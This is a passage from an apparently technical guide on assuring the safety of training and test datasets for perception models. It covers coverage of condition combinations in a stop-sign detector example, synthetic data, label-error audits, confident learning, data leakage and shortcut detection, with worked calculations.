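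In their paper on automation features, Abbaspour and colleagues stress that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for two-way links between safety requirements and data requirements. If no data requirement follows from a safety requirement, the dataset probably has a gap. A data requirement that supports no safety requirement may be unnecessary, or somebody may have forgotten to write down the hazard behind it.

Verification can only be as good as the requirements it checks. In their paper on dataset safety, Abbaspour and colleagues give three examples, and all three would let large gaps through:

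- The real-world test set must have at least 2,200 frames. At 30 frames a second, 73 seconds of video from one street would be enough.
- The training and validation sets must have at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A set of 11,000 with 9,500 annotated fails, but 10,000 annotated pictures of one junction at noon would pass. The paper does ask reviewers to judge whether 10,000 images are enough for the operating domain, and that judgement is the difficult part.
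- The set must include pedestrians who are no more than 70% hidden. The tests check values just below and above 70%, but a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view also complies. To find a gap, the team would need a minimum number of pictures at each level of concealment.

### Safety analysis of a dataset

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), reviewers apply guide words to each line of the data specification, much as they applied them earlier to the detector's outputs. For "stop signs at night", they would consider a set with no night pictures ("no"), a set with only a few, taken on well-lit streets ("less"), and a set with dusk pictures labelled as night ("wrong"). *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes a version for computer vision that pairs guide words with physical quantities. For example, pairing "more" with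 the intensity of a light source gives overexposed objects. A stop sign in full headlights could be overexposed at night, and a specification that asks only for "dark" pictures might leave out this case.

Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard and works back to its causes. Suppose the car fails to stop because the detector missed a sign half hidden by leaves, and the training set has no such signs. There are several possible reasons:

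- The specification does not ask for them.
- The collection cars drove only in winter, when the trees were bare.
- A selection program discarded the pictures because the signs were hard to see.

Each cause needs a different remedy, and collecting another winter of driving data would not help with any of them. Abbaspour and colleagues note that a fault tree needs a hazard that has already been identified, while a HAZOP takes a lot of work and depends on expert judgement. They recommend using both, together with FMEA and STPA.

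*From Silos to Systems* (2024), a paper on hazard analysis for AI, lists five hazards in producing a clinical training set: the set may violate privacy rules, be unbalanced, contain wrong labels, be too small, or include features that exist only because a physician already suspected the illness. Such features are a form of data leakage, but they are also a sign that some patients are missing from the data.

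Suppose 100 patients have an illness and physicians order the confirming test for only 70 of them. The records contain 70 cases. The other 30 patients appear as healthy, or do not appear at all if the developers select only patients with a test result. A model that finds the 70 and misses the 30 has a sensitivity of 100% on the records and 70% in the hospital. More records from the same hospital would probably have the same gap, since the same physicians decide whom to test. To find the missing cases, the team would have to test some patients whom nobody suspects of being ill, or follow patients long enough to catch late diagnoses.

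Medical device makers now also have a document on the data life cycle, PD IEC PAS 63621, from 2026. According to BSI's *How PD IEC PAS 63621:2026 sets a new benchmark*, it covers creating, validating and continually improving datasets, and ties data quality to risk management.

### More cells than pictures

The most direct check for missing pictures is to count them. The completeness requirement in the stop-sign example asks for every viable one of the 1,728 combinations of the six features, and it applies to all 43 classes of sign in the German dataset:

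$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 43 = 74{,}304 \text{ cells}$$

With about 52,000 pictures, at least 30% of the cells must be empty even if no two pictures share a cell. Hawkins also sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing, so the remaining 41,600 pictures could fill at most 56% of the cells.

The real share must be far lower, because conditions on the road are very unequal. Even if every picture had the same chance of landing in every cell, the 52,000 would fill only about half of them:

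$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{74{,}304}\right)^{52{,}000} \approx 0.50$$

Suppose that 2% of stop-sign pictures show heavy rain, 10% are dark and 5% show a half-hidden sign, and that these conditions are independent. A class with 1,200 pictures would then have, on average, $1{,}200 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.12$ pictures with all three. The team would need about 10,000 pictures to expect one.

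### Which combinations are viable?

The requirement may still be achievable if many combinations are not viable, but Hawkins does not define "viable". A team could plausibly exclude combinations that seem physically impossible. It might decide that sunlight cannot cause glare in dense fog, which removes 324 combinations per class, and that heavy rain never falls in bright light, which removes 144. Since 27 combinations appear in both groups, 1,287 remain per class. Across all classes, that leaves 55,341 cells, which is still more than the number of pictures.

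The second exclusion is also wrong. Heavy showers sometimes fall in bright sunshine, and a low sun over a wet road makes detection by camera difficult. If the team had used common sense to rule out those cells, its coverage figure would have gone up, but the detector would have stayed untested in those conditions.

Sahu and Carlan use a tool that proposes new combinations of conditions to collect, which could include "sunny with snow and a rainbow". They would filter these suggestions by how likely the combination is in real life and how hard it is to obtain. Likelihood is a reasonable criterion if the team also considers severity, but difficulty is a poor reason to call a combination unviable, because rare and dangerous conditions are often the hardest to photograph. It would be better to keep the combination in the table, mark its cell as empty, and have a named person either accept the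 gap or keep the car out of those conditions.

### Pairwise coverage

A cheaper rule asks only that every pair of values from two different features appears together in at least one picture. The features have 15 possible pairings, and the number of pairs of values is

$$3(4 \times 4) + 9(4 \times 3) + 3(3 \times 3) = 48 + 108 + 27 = 183$$

for each class of sign. One picture covers 15 of these pairs at once. The same idea works for any number $k$ of features, and engineers call the result $k$-projection coverage:

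$$C_k = \frac{\text{combinations of } k \text{ values found in the data}}{\text{viable combinations of } k \text{ values}}$$

| Rule | Combinations to cover per class | Fewest pictures per class | Fewest pictures for 43 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 21 | 4 | 172 |
| Every pair of values | 183 | at least 16 | at least 688 |
| Every triple of values | 847 | at least 64 | at least 2,752 |
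| Every full combination | 1,728 | 1,728 | 74,304 |

Checking pairs of values, such as night and rain, can find gaps that checking single values misses. Visage Technologies examined BDD100K, a public set of driving scenes, and found plenty of pictures from both day and night. It found a gap only when it combined time of day with weather. Most of the night scenes had clear weather, and few had rain or snow.

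But a dataset can cover every pair of conditions and still lack a dangerous triple. Take three conditions that are either present or absent: rain, darkness and a half-hidden sign. Four pictures, one with none of the conditions and three that each show a different two, cover every pair of values, but no picture shows all three conditions together. A reasonable compromise is to require every pair and add the triples that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous. Hawkins does something similar for the verification data, adding fog combined with hidden signs in low light after consulting domain experts.

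A filled cell is also weak evidence that the model will do well there. Sahu and Carlan point out that a single picture can satisfy the measure for a critical scenario. The kidney data, which came mostly from men, would pass any check that required only that both sexes be present. The plan should therefore set a minimum number of different signs or patients, rather than pictures, for each cell.

### Coverage and representativeness

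A dataset is representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they do in use. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data* calls for training data that are "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment and also cover all operating scenarios. These aims conflict when a condition is rare. Severe fog, for example, appears in very few pictures in a representative sample of British driving, so including as many pictures of it as of every other condition would make the dataset much less representative.

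For training, extra fog is often useful, within limits. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), in a newer edition of its guidance on data safety, cautions that training on more frequent rare events may impair a system's "sunny day" performance. For estimating risk, a team can keep the extra pictures and correct the average afterwards. If $p_c$ is the share of driving in condition $c$ and $m_c$ the share of signs missed there, then

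$$\text{miss rate on the road} = \sum_c p_c\, m_c$$

Suppose the detector misses 1% of signs in clear air and 20% in fog. If a quarter of the test pictures show fog, its average miss rate on the test set is 5.75%. If fog makes up 2% of actual driving, the rate on the road is 1.38%. Correcting the average for road conditions requires $p_c$, the share of driving done in each condition, from a source outside the dataset, such as weather records. The corrected average should never replace the separate result for fog.

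A representative sample can also be used to estimate how much the empty cells matter, since most of them may be so rare that a car hardly ever meets them. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next observation has a new combination at roughly the share of observations whose combination has occurred exactly once. If 10,000 randomly chosen stop signs include 40 with a combination found on no other sign, about 0.4% of the signs the car meets will have a combination missing from the data. In the earlier example, the car could miss only one sign in 2,000, or 0.05%, so the detector would have to handle most of these new combinations correctly.

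### Four remedies in the stop-sign example

Hawkins describes what the team did about the gaps it found. Some of the remedies meet the requirement as the team wrote it, but others meet it only if the team reads it differently.

The pictures come from a different camera than the one the car will use. Hawkins considers them representative because the two cameras perform comparably and their images have the same resolution. His note to the requirement also mentions the camera's position on the vehicle, which the check does not cover. Germans also drive on the right, where most of their signs stand, whereas British signs stand mainly on the left. Mirroring the pictures would move the signs to the correct side but reverse the lettering. The evidence supports only part of the requirement. A short drive in Britain with both cameras on the same car would allow a more direct comparison.

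Removing the signs that do not apply in the UK from the German dataset meets the relevance requirement. However, the dataset would still lack British signs that are not used on German roads, and the balance requirement is for an equal number of samples of every sign in the UK regulations. The team can meet this requirement only by adding pictures from Britain or synthetic ones.

Warning signs for particular animals were scarce, so the team merged them into one class. It also discarded some of the many speed-limit signs. The classes are now balanced, but the requirement applied to each road sign, and the merged class might consist almost entirely of deer signs. Merging also improves the coverage figure without adding any pictures, because there are fewer cells to cover. If three classes became one, the number of cells would drop from 74,304 to 70,848. The merger is defensible if the car reacts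 to all these signs in the same way, but then the team should change the requirement, give that reason and have someone accept the change.

Discarding speed-limit signs can create new gaps. If the team keeps a random quarter of them, a cell with three pictures has a 42% chance of losing all three ($0.75^3$). The team should discard pictures from common conditions first and keep all those from rare ones.

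**Heavy rain.** The dataset had too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. Hawkins doesn't say how many were found or how many were needed. The requirement is for samples, not specifically photographs, so synthetic images can formally meet it. But all the images must also be representative of those from the car's camera, and nobody has yet shown that the synthetic ones are.

### How synthetic data can fill a gap

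Synthetic pictures can come from a simulator that draws an entire scene, a program that alters a real photograph, or a generative model that produces new image content from patterns in its training data. In the stop-sign example, the team used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

A standard fog model shows how the second method works. For each pixel, it mixes the colour $J$ of the clear picture with the colour $A$ of the fog, depending on the distance $d$ to the object and the density $\beta$ of the fog:

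$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

With a visibility of 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre. A sign 20 metres away then keeps 55% of its contrast, and one 80 metres away keeps only 9%. The program therefore needs the distance to every object. If it adds the same haze to the whole picture, near signs become too faint or distant ones too clear. The formula also leaves out droplets on the lens and the glow of the car's headlights in the fog.

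Hawkins has people inspect a random sample of the AI-generated pictures to see whether they are relevant and accurate. If 300 randomly chosen pictures show no fault, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. However, this only covers faults that a person can see. The detector may react to a faint texture that the generator leaves on every wet road, and learn nothing about rain. Some further checks would help:

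1. Keep some real pictures of heavy rain out of training. Train one detector with the synthetic rain and another without it, and test both on the real rain. If only the results on synthetic rain improve, the new pictures have not filled the gap.
2. Compare one detector's errors on real and synthetic rain of similar strength. If it misses 20% of signs in the real rain and 5% in the synthetic, the artificial rain is too easy.
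3. Repeat the tests in dry weather, in case the additions have made the detector worse there.

All of them need some real rain, but a few hundred pictures for a test are much easier to get than enough for training.

Using one generator for both training and test data would undermine the test result, because a detector could pass by recognising the generator's style. The Safety-Critical Systems Club wants teams to avoid using data from the same simulators, tools or mathematical models in both the training and validation sets. For the same reason, Abbaspour and colleagues claim too much when they suggest that simulated shadows in a test set provide objective evidence that a system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. Images with simulated shadows can reveal a weakness, but a good result on them is convincing only if the shadows resemble real ones.

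### Conditions that nobody listed

Sahu and Carlan show that a dataset can have gaps despite a high coverage score. They trained a model to mark railway tracks in pictures taken from trains and trams, using 4,200 images, and tested it on 1,000 others. Their labels could be combined into 714 pairs, and the data covered 712 of them, or 99.7%. But they had chosen the labels by hand, and the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Because there was no label for fog, the lack of foggy images did not lower the score.

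They then added artificial fog to all the test images, and the mean intersection over union dropped from 57.68% to 43.87%. Their second experiment used a German traffic-sign benchmark with 43 classes and no snow. Their model failed to recognise 3.33% of stop signs in the original pictures and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. Hawkins's six features also omit snow, although it falls on British roads, so his team could fill all 74,304 cells and still have no picture of a sign with snow on it.

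The experiments do not show how the models would perform in real fog or snow, and Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic test data can adequately replace collected data. They obtained their most extreme result, 98.33% of stop signs missed, with images altered to produce patterns of activity inside the network that the test data had not triggered. Such images may not resemble anything a camera would record. The fog result is more useful to a safety team because trains clearly do run in fog.

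Their reply to the problem is a process that looks for several kinds of defect in turn:

1. Choose a measure of data quality and write down which defect it can reveal. Pairwise coverage, for example, reveals missing combinations.
2. Apply it, and collect new data if the result is below the target.
3. Test the model on the new data. If it does worse than before, the additions have exposed a weakness.
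4. Choose another measure that can reveal a different defect, and repeat.

The third step keeps a team from adding thousands of easy pictures just to raise a coverage figure. The team should still keep new pictures that the model handles well, as evidence of how it performs in that condition. If the team kept only the failures, the test set would overstate the error rate.

Teams can also examine the specification before they have a model. If several teams write requirements independently, comparing their lists can give a rough estimate of how many conditions they all missed. Suppose one team lists 20 conditions and another lists 18, with 15 in common. The capture–recapture method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a total of $20 \times 18 / 15 = 24$. The teams have named 23 between them, which suggests that one is still missing. If both teams tend to miss the same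 conditions, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low, so the second list should come from people with different experience, such as driving instructors or road-maintenance crews.

### Feeding field data back

No list will be complete, so the Safety-Critical Systems Club considers it crucial to have a process for extending the system when it meets something unknown. Abbaspour and colleagues call the usual process a "data flywheel", in which developers collect cases the model got wrong in use, correct the labels, retrain the model and release it again.

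The cars need a way to recognise which pictures to send back. Developers can watch for a drop in the model's confidence, compare the numerical features it computes from new pictures with those from the training set, or use a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Sahu and Carlan tried a monitor of the last kind. In the snowy pictures that the monitor let through, the model missed 7.9% of stop signs, compared with 32.6% without the monitor. The benefit depends on how many pictures it rejected. A monitor that rejects most snowy pictures leaves the car without a working stop-sign detector in snow, and the car then needs a safe way to slow down or stop.

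A stop sign that the detector misses with complete confidence may trigger none of these alarms, because the model's output looks the same as it would on a road without a sign. The plan should include triggers that do not depend on the detector, such as a map that shows a stop sign there or a safety driver who brakes when the car does not.

Adding data can also unbalance a dataset. Visage Technologies gives the example of a team that adds pictures of electric kick scooters. People tend to ride them in dry, sunny weather, so the team may reach its target for scooters but end up with a smaller share of rainy scenes. The team therefore has to repeat the whole coverage check after each addition. In ISO/PAS 8800, a retrained model goes through revalidation and renewed approval before it goes back into cars.

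## Finding errors in the data that were collected

A dataset can cover every condition on the team's list and still have faults. Some labels may be wrong, some test pictures may be nearly identical to training pictures, or the pictures may contain a clue to the answer that will be missing on the road. Counting pictures won't reveal these faults. A test score may not reveal them either, because wrong labels usually lower it while near copies and clues raise it, and these effects can offset each other.

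*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found all of these faults in one dataset. RVL-CDIP holds 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and budgets, and researchers have used it since 2015 as the standard test for programs that sort documents. About 10.5% of its labels are wrong, 35.2% of its test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, and numbers stamped on the pages reveal the category. The best published accuracy is 98.8%, but a program that never repeated a wrong label would have scored only about 91%, so the most accurate program must have learned to reproduce most of the mistakes. When Larson and Leach corrected all the faults together and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

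### How labels go wrong

A label for an object detector can be wrong because the box is missing, is in the wrong place, or names the wrong class. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four well-known datasets and compared the results with the original labels. Two of the datasets, Cityscapes and KITTI, contain street scenes, and the other two, COCO and Pascal VOC, contain everyday photographs. The percentages below are relative to the number of original boxes. The figures in brackets count only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new labellers largely agreed.

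| Dataset | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% (3.6%) | 3.8% (2.1%) | 0.1% (0.1%) |
| COCO | 44.1% (7.3%) | 21.0% (9.5%) | 0.7% (0.3%) |
| KITTI | 57.4% (2.4%) | 18.1% (5.5%) | 2.6% (1.2%) |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% (2.4%) | 7.0% (4.1%) | 0.2% (0.1%) |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main source of label errors in all four datasets. This is true when all the errors are counted, but among large, clear objects, misplaced boxes are more common in three of the four. Some of the missing boxes in KITTI are also deliberate, since its makers marked regions that labellers could ignore.

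For the stop-sign detector, the full count is more relevant. With a camera whose focal length is 2,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres across is 40 pixels high at 37.5 metres and only 19 pixels high at 80 metres. Over more than half of the required range, it is therefore one of the small objects that labellers tend to overlook.

An overlooked sign harms training because the program treats it as background and penalises the detector for finding it. On the KITTI dataset, for example, YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original labels, scored an average precision of 74.7% against those labels and 26.7% against the completed ones. The score of Grounding DINO, which looks for objects from a written description, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because many of its supposed false detections were real objects. Penquitt and colleagues suspect that the trained detectors had learned the habits of the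 original labellers.

Labels are often wrong because nobody defined the categories. RVL-CDIP has no published definitions, and 31% of its pages labelled "letter" were mislabelled. Of the letters that Larson and Leach could move to another category, 84% were memos. Other errors need an expert to resolve. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To establish that one picture showed a sidewinder and not a Saharan horned viper, they had to trace it back to a biologist in Utah.

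They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and a face in a mirror as a face. A stop-sign team has the same kind of question about a sign printed on an advertising board, reflected in a shop window or held up by a road worker. If the plan doesn't answer it, each labeller will. (Somebody may also plant false data on purpose, which is mainly a worry for models trained on text from the web.)

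### Double labelling

The usual precaution is to have two people label the same pictures without seeing each other's answers. The share of pictures on which they agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common. Suppose 10% of the pictures show a stop sign, and two labellers say "stop sign" at random for 10% of them. They will agree on $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 82\%$ of the pictures without looking at any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

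$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the labellers agree on 96% of the pictures, $\kappa = (0.96 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.78$. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Larson and Leach used a version of kappa for larger groups of labellers and measured 0.74 on whether a page's category was right, using a sample of 1,500 pages. They measured 0.918 on whether a page contained sensitive personal data, which is a more clear-cut question. A low kappa is most useful early, when the team can still rewrite an unclear rule.

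Labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong. If two labellers each overlook 10% of the signs independently, both overlook only 1%. But if both overlook the signs half hidden by leaves, the second labeller catches almost nothing the first missed. Volkov and colleagues point out that a majority vote reduces random errors but not the biases labellers share. They also cite evidence that one expert's label is better than the average of ten from untrained workers when the categories are closely related.

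Seeing the earlier label can bias a second labeller towards it. Penquitt and colleagues compared answers given with and without a suggested class. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggestion raised the share of votes for that class by 17 percentage points, but they found no such effect in KITTI. A team that is checking classes should therefore hide the earlier labels. When the team is looking for missing boxes, showing the existing ones helps labellers concentrate on objects that are still unmarked.

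### Confident learning

Labelling everything twice is expensive, so many teams use a trained model to pick out suspicious labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method. It needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities, and it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into parts, four for instance. Train a model on three and predict the classes in the fourth, and repeat until every picture has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
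2. For each class $j$, take the $n_j$ pictures with that label and average the probability that the model gives to $j$. This is the class threshold:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

3. Count a picture as truly belonging to class $j$ if its probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If it passes several thresholds, use the class with the highest probability. If it passes none, leave it out.
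4. Enter the counts in a table of given against true labels, and scale each row so that it adds up to the number of pictures with that label.

Suppose a team has 100 pictures labelled "stop" and 200 labelled "give way", and for simplicity the model gives only a few different probabilities:

| Given label | Pictures | Probability of "stop" | Probability of "give way" | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
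| Stop | 80 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Stop |
| Stop | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Neither |
| Stop | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Give way |
| Give way | 170 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Give way |
| Give way | 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Neither |
| Give way | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Stop |

The thresholds are

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \frac{80(0.9) + 10(0.4) + 10(0.1)}{100} = 0.77 \qquad t_{\text{give way}} = \frac{170(0.8) + 20(0.6) + 10(0.1)}{200} = 0.745$$

The "stop" row has counts of 80 and 10, which the team multiplies by 100/90. The "give way" row has 10 and 170, which it multiplies by 200/180. The estimated table is then:

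| | Truly stop | Truly give way |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled stop | 88.9 | 11.1 |
| Labelled give way | 11.1 | 188.9 |

The method estimates that about 22 of the 300 labels, or 7.4%, are wrong, and picks out 20 pictures for a person to check. Flagging every picture whose label isn't the more likely class would also have included the ten "stop" pictures with a probability of 0.6 for "give way". The thresholds leave those out because 0.6 is low for a give-way sign. They also help if the model is overconfident about one class, since that class then gets a higher threshold.

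### What the method misses

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the errors exactly under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is doubtful on real roads, because people are more likely to mislabel a dirty or half-hidden stop sign than a clean one. Another is that the model's probabilities are close enough to the ideal ones, which won't be true of a model trained on consistently wrong labels. In RVL-CDIP, letters and memos are confused throughout the training set too, so the models learn this confusion and are confident in the wrong label. Larson and Leach therefore had seven student volunteers read all 400,000 pages, which took about two years.

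This form of confident learning also checks only existing labels, so it can't find a sign that was never labeled. Other tools compare a detector's boxes with the labeled ones. Penquitt and colleagues tested three of these tools on real errors, and all three did worse than simply listing the detector's unmatched boxes in order of confidence. Even when cut off at the best point, that list contained only 62% of the errors on KITTI, and only 57% of its entries were real errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%.

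No ranking can recover an object if the detector drew no box for it. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of pedestrians in KITTI with 330 known missing or badly placed labels. One detector proposed boxes for 260 of them and another for only 186. The missed errors are likely to involve pedestrians that are hard to detect. A safety team therefore needs people to search some whole images without help from a model.

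### What audits have found

In 2021 Northcutt and others estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong, according to *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic language model. That audit also showed that correcting the labels can change which model ranks first. Newer audits of single datasets report higher error rates, such as 10.5% for RVL-CDIP and about 12% for ImageNet. The higher rates don't show that labels have got worse, because the datasets differ and the 2021 figure was a lower bound.

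The most recent audit shows how much the estimated error rate depends on who checks the labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared two independent human relabellings of ImageNet's validation images. One relabelling put the share of wrong original labels at 11.1% and the other at 15.7%, and they agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the images.

Guo's main result is that, of the images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of failure a tester would hope to find. A team that collects its detector's failures into a special test set may therefore be collecting many labelling errors. Checking the labels of those failures first is also an efficient way to find errors. In ImageNet-A, a published set of hard images, about 10% of the labels were wrong, no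 worse than in ordinary ImageNet. It may have helped that people picked out clear pictures of single objects from those the models had failed on.

### Near copies in the test set

Data leakage occurs when a model trains on information it won't have once deployed, or when the training and test data overlap. It can occur even when the labels are correct. The stop-sign example may have this problem.

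Hawkins doesn't name the source of his German pictures, but their number and the 43 classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 51,840 pictures. According to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023), the benchmark's training pictures come in tracks of 30, each showing a single physical sign. The official split takes account of the tracks.

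If a team ignored the tracks and drew the 20% for internal testing at random, the training set would contain on average $29 \times 0.8 \approx 23$ other pictures of the sign in each test picture. The chance that it contained none would be $0.2^{29}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-21}$. The test would measure how well the detector recognises signs it has already seen. Hawkins doesn't say whether his team kept all the pictures of each sign in the same set, but a plan should require this.

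Keeping the pictures in each track together also shows how little data there is. If all the pictures come in tracks of 30, the dataset has about 1,700 different signs, or 40 per class. A fifth of the dataset would then include about eight stop signs, far too few to check a limit of one missed sign in 2,000.

*Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) describes a dataset of 200 sign categories that avoids the problem: all pictures of one physical sign are either in the training set or in the test set. The same principle applies to people, places and periods of time:

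| What stays together | Example | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Person | All scans of one patient go into the same set | The hospital or the scanner |
| Place | All pictures of one junction go into the same set | The camera, the season, the style of local roads |
| Time | The team trains on earlier months and tests on later ones | Places that the car visits again |

The test set should differ from the training set in the same ways that conditions in use will. A car will drive through new junctions on new days, so its test set should come from junctions and days that are not in the training set.

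Overlap in location between training and test data matters most when the thing a program must predict stays in one place. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two datasets for programs that map the road while the car is driving. Cars often passed the same locations in the training, validation and test data, so a program could do well by remembering the street. When the researchers separated the sets by area, scores fell significantly, and some earlier conclusions about the best design became doubtful. Stop-sign detectors could have the same problem, because stop signs also stay in one place.

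### Searching for duplicates

If nobody recorded where the pictures came from, the team has to look for copies. A common tool is the perceptual hash, a short code calculated from a picture so that nearly identical pictures get similar codes. Abbaspour and colleagues mention its use on KITTI and another driving dataset. Perceptual hashing works well for successive frames, but probably not for pictures of the same sign taken from 60 metres and from 20 metres.

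Larson and Leach found hashes unsuitable for scanned pages, because two scans of one page can differ in noise and distortion, and two completed copies of a form contain different entries. They counted forms with the same template as near-duplicates, since layout largely determines the category. Their search has two steps. First, a general image model turns each page into a list of 512 numbers, which the program uses to find the ten training pages most similar to each test page. The program then compares the test page with each of those ten, matching small visual features and the recognised text.

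On 1,472 hand-judged pairs, every match the program reported was real, but it missed 17% of the true ones, so the 35.2% overlap between the test and training sets is a minimum. A new random split would not have helped, because the validation set overlaps with the training set just as much (35.4%). The overlap ranges from 2% for file folders to 82% for product specifications, so an average score can hide categories in which few test pages are new. Across categories, overlap has almost no correlation with the rate of wrong labels, so checking for overlap cannot replace checking the labels, or the reverse.

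A road team can avoid most of this work by storing the position, date and drive number with every picture from the first day of collection.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the real world. For example, a program might be trained to detect cancer using scans from two hospitals. Hospital A is a specialist centre, and 400 of its 500 scans show cancer. Hospital B's 500 scans come from routine checks, and 100 of them show cancer. The program could learn to recognise only the hospital, perhaps from a mark in the corner or the look of the scanner's images. If it answered "cancer" for every scan from A and "healthy" for every scan from B, it would be right 80% of the time. Splitting the data by patient wouldn't expose this shortcut, because the training and test sets would both contain scans from both hospitals.

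The identification codes stamped on RVL-CDIP's pages can be used to predict the pages' categories. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and 92% of a sample carried a code that the parties had added for the court. Documents of the same kind tend to have neighbouring numbers, and about 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5. Larson and Leach trained a simple classifier on features of the codes alone, and it put 69% of the pages in the right category, compared with about 6% by chance. The file names contain the same numbers and gave almost the same result.

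Any team can repeat this last experiment before it trains a detector. The team trains a small model to predict the label from information that should be irrelevant, such as file names, camera numbers, dates and image sizes. If the model does much better than chance, the dataset contains a possible shortcut. The team needs other checks to find out whether the detector uses that shortcut.

In **masking**, the team hides a suspected clue and measures the change in accuracy. The method works only for clues that somebody suspects. When Larson and Leach painted over the codes with white, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 points. White patches might disturb a model by themselves, but a test on 445 CVs gives some evidence against that, because black or white boxes over small areas of personal data changed none of another classifier's predictions. A careful team would also mask a patch of the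 same size elsewhere in the picture for comparison.

**Balanced subsets.** The team selects a set of test cases in which the clue does not predict the answer. With 100 cancer scans and 100 healthy ones from each hospital, the accuracy of the program that recognises only the hospital drops from 80% to 50%. For the stop-sign detector, the line painted across the road at the junction is an obvious clue. The subset would need stop signs where the line is worn away or covered by snow, and stop lines at traffic lights without a stop sign. Such cases may be rare, so the team has to ask for them before collection.

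**Held-out sites.** The team tests the model on data from a hospital, city or archive that contributed nothing to training. This can reveal clues that nobody thought of. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 documents in the same categories from other sources. Models that use only the image lost up to 28 points on them, while models that read the text lost 3 to 4. The loss has more than one cause, because most of the new documents had never been on paper and so also look different. A drop at a new site is a reason to investigate, and masking or balanced subsets can then help find the cause.

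Researchers could have found the problem with RVL-CDIP much earlier, but 29 of the 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed tested document classification only on data from the same archive, where most pages carry a code.

### Rules for the audit

Before labelling begins, the plan should set the tolerated error rate, the size of the audit sample and who has the authority to change labels. Once a team has seen the audit results, it will be tempted to decide that they are good enough.

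The plan should tolerate a lower rate of label errors in test data than in training data. The car in the example is allowed to miss one stop sign in 2,000, or 0.05%. If the labellers left out 0.5% of the signs in the test set and the detector misses the same ones, the test won't count those misses, even though they are ten times the number permitted. The plan also needs separate limits for missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes, and for each class that matters to safety. In RVL-CDIP, the overall error rate is 10.5%, but the rate is 1.5% for CVs and 31% for letters.

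The auditors should sample whole pictures at random. Hawkins has people check the accuracy of the boxes in a random sample. This will find misplaced boxes, but it won't find missing ones unless the checkers also search the rest of each picture. The auditors should count distinct signs rather than frames, since 30 frames of one sign probably share the same mistake. Pictures that a model has flagged are worth checking too, but the team must keep them out of the estimate of the error rate, because they contain far more errors than the rest.

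Suppose the plan tolerates less than 2% wrong labels for stop signs. The auditors check 500 different signs and accept the labels if they find no more than four errors:

| True share of wrong labels | Chance that the labels pass |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 3% |

The rule rarely accepts a bad set, but it also rejects more than half of the sets with an error rate of 1%, which is acceptable under the plan. A larger sample reduces these false rejections. The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error, and they don't. An earlier sample of 16,000 RVL-CDIP pages gave an error rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points below that of the full review, a larger gap than chance would explain. The team can measure how many errors its auditors miss by planting known errors in the sample.

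Careless corrections can make a dataset worse. In their study of pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling introduced more errors than it removed. The cheapest method asked 11 people a single question, whether the object was a pedestrian. Asking two questions instead (whether it was a real human, and what the person was doing) and collecting more answers in disputed cases gave better labels, at about twice the cost per box. In the RVL-CDIP review, the project lead checked every page that an annotator had marked as wrong or unsure, and a sample of those marked as right.

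A model may propose a correction, but a person should decide whether to accept it. Volkov and colleagues report a test of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on difficult images. When the model disagreed with trained annotators, they accepted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases. Newer models may do better, but they can still repeat errors in the labels they learned from.

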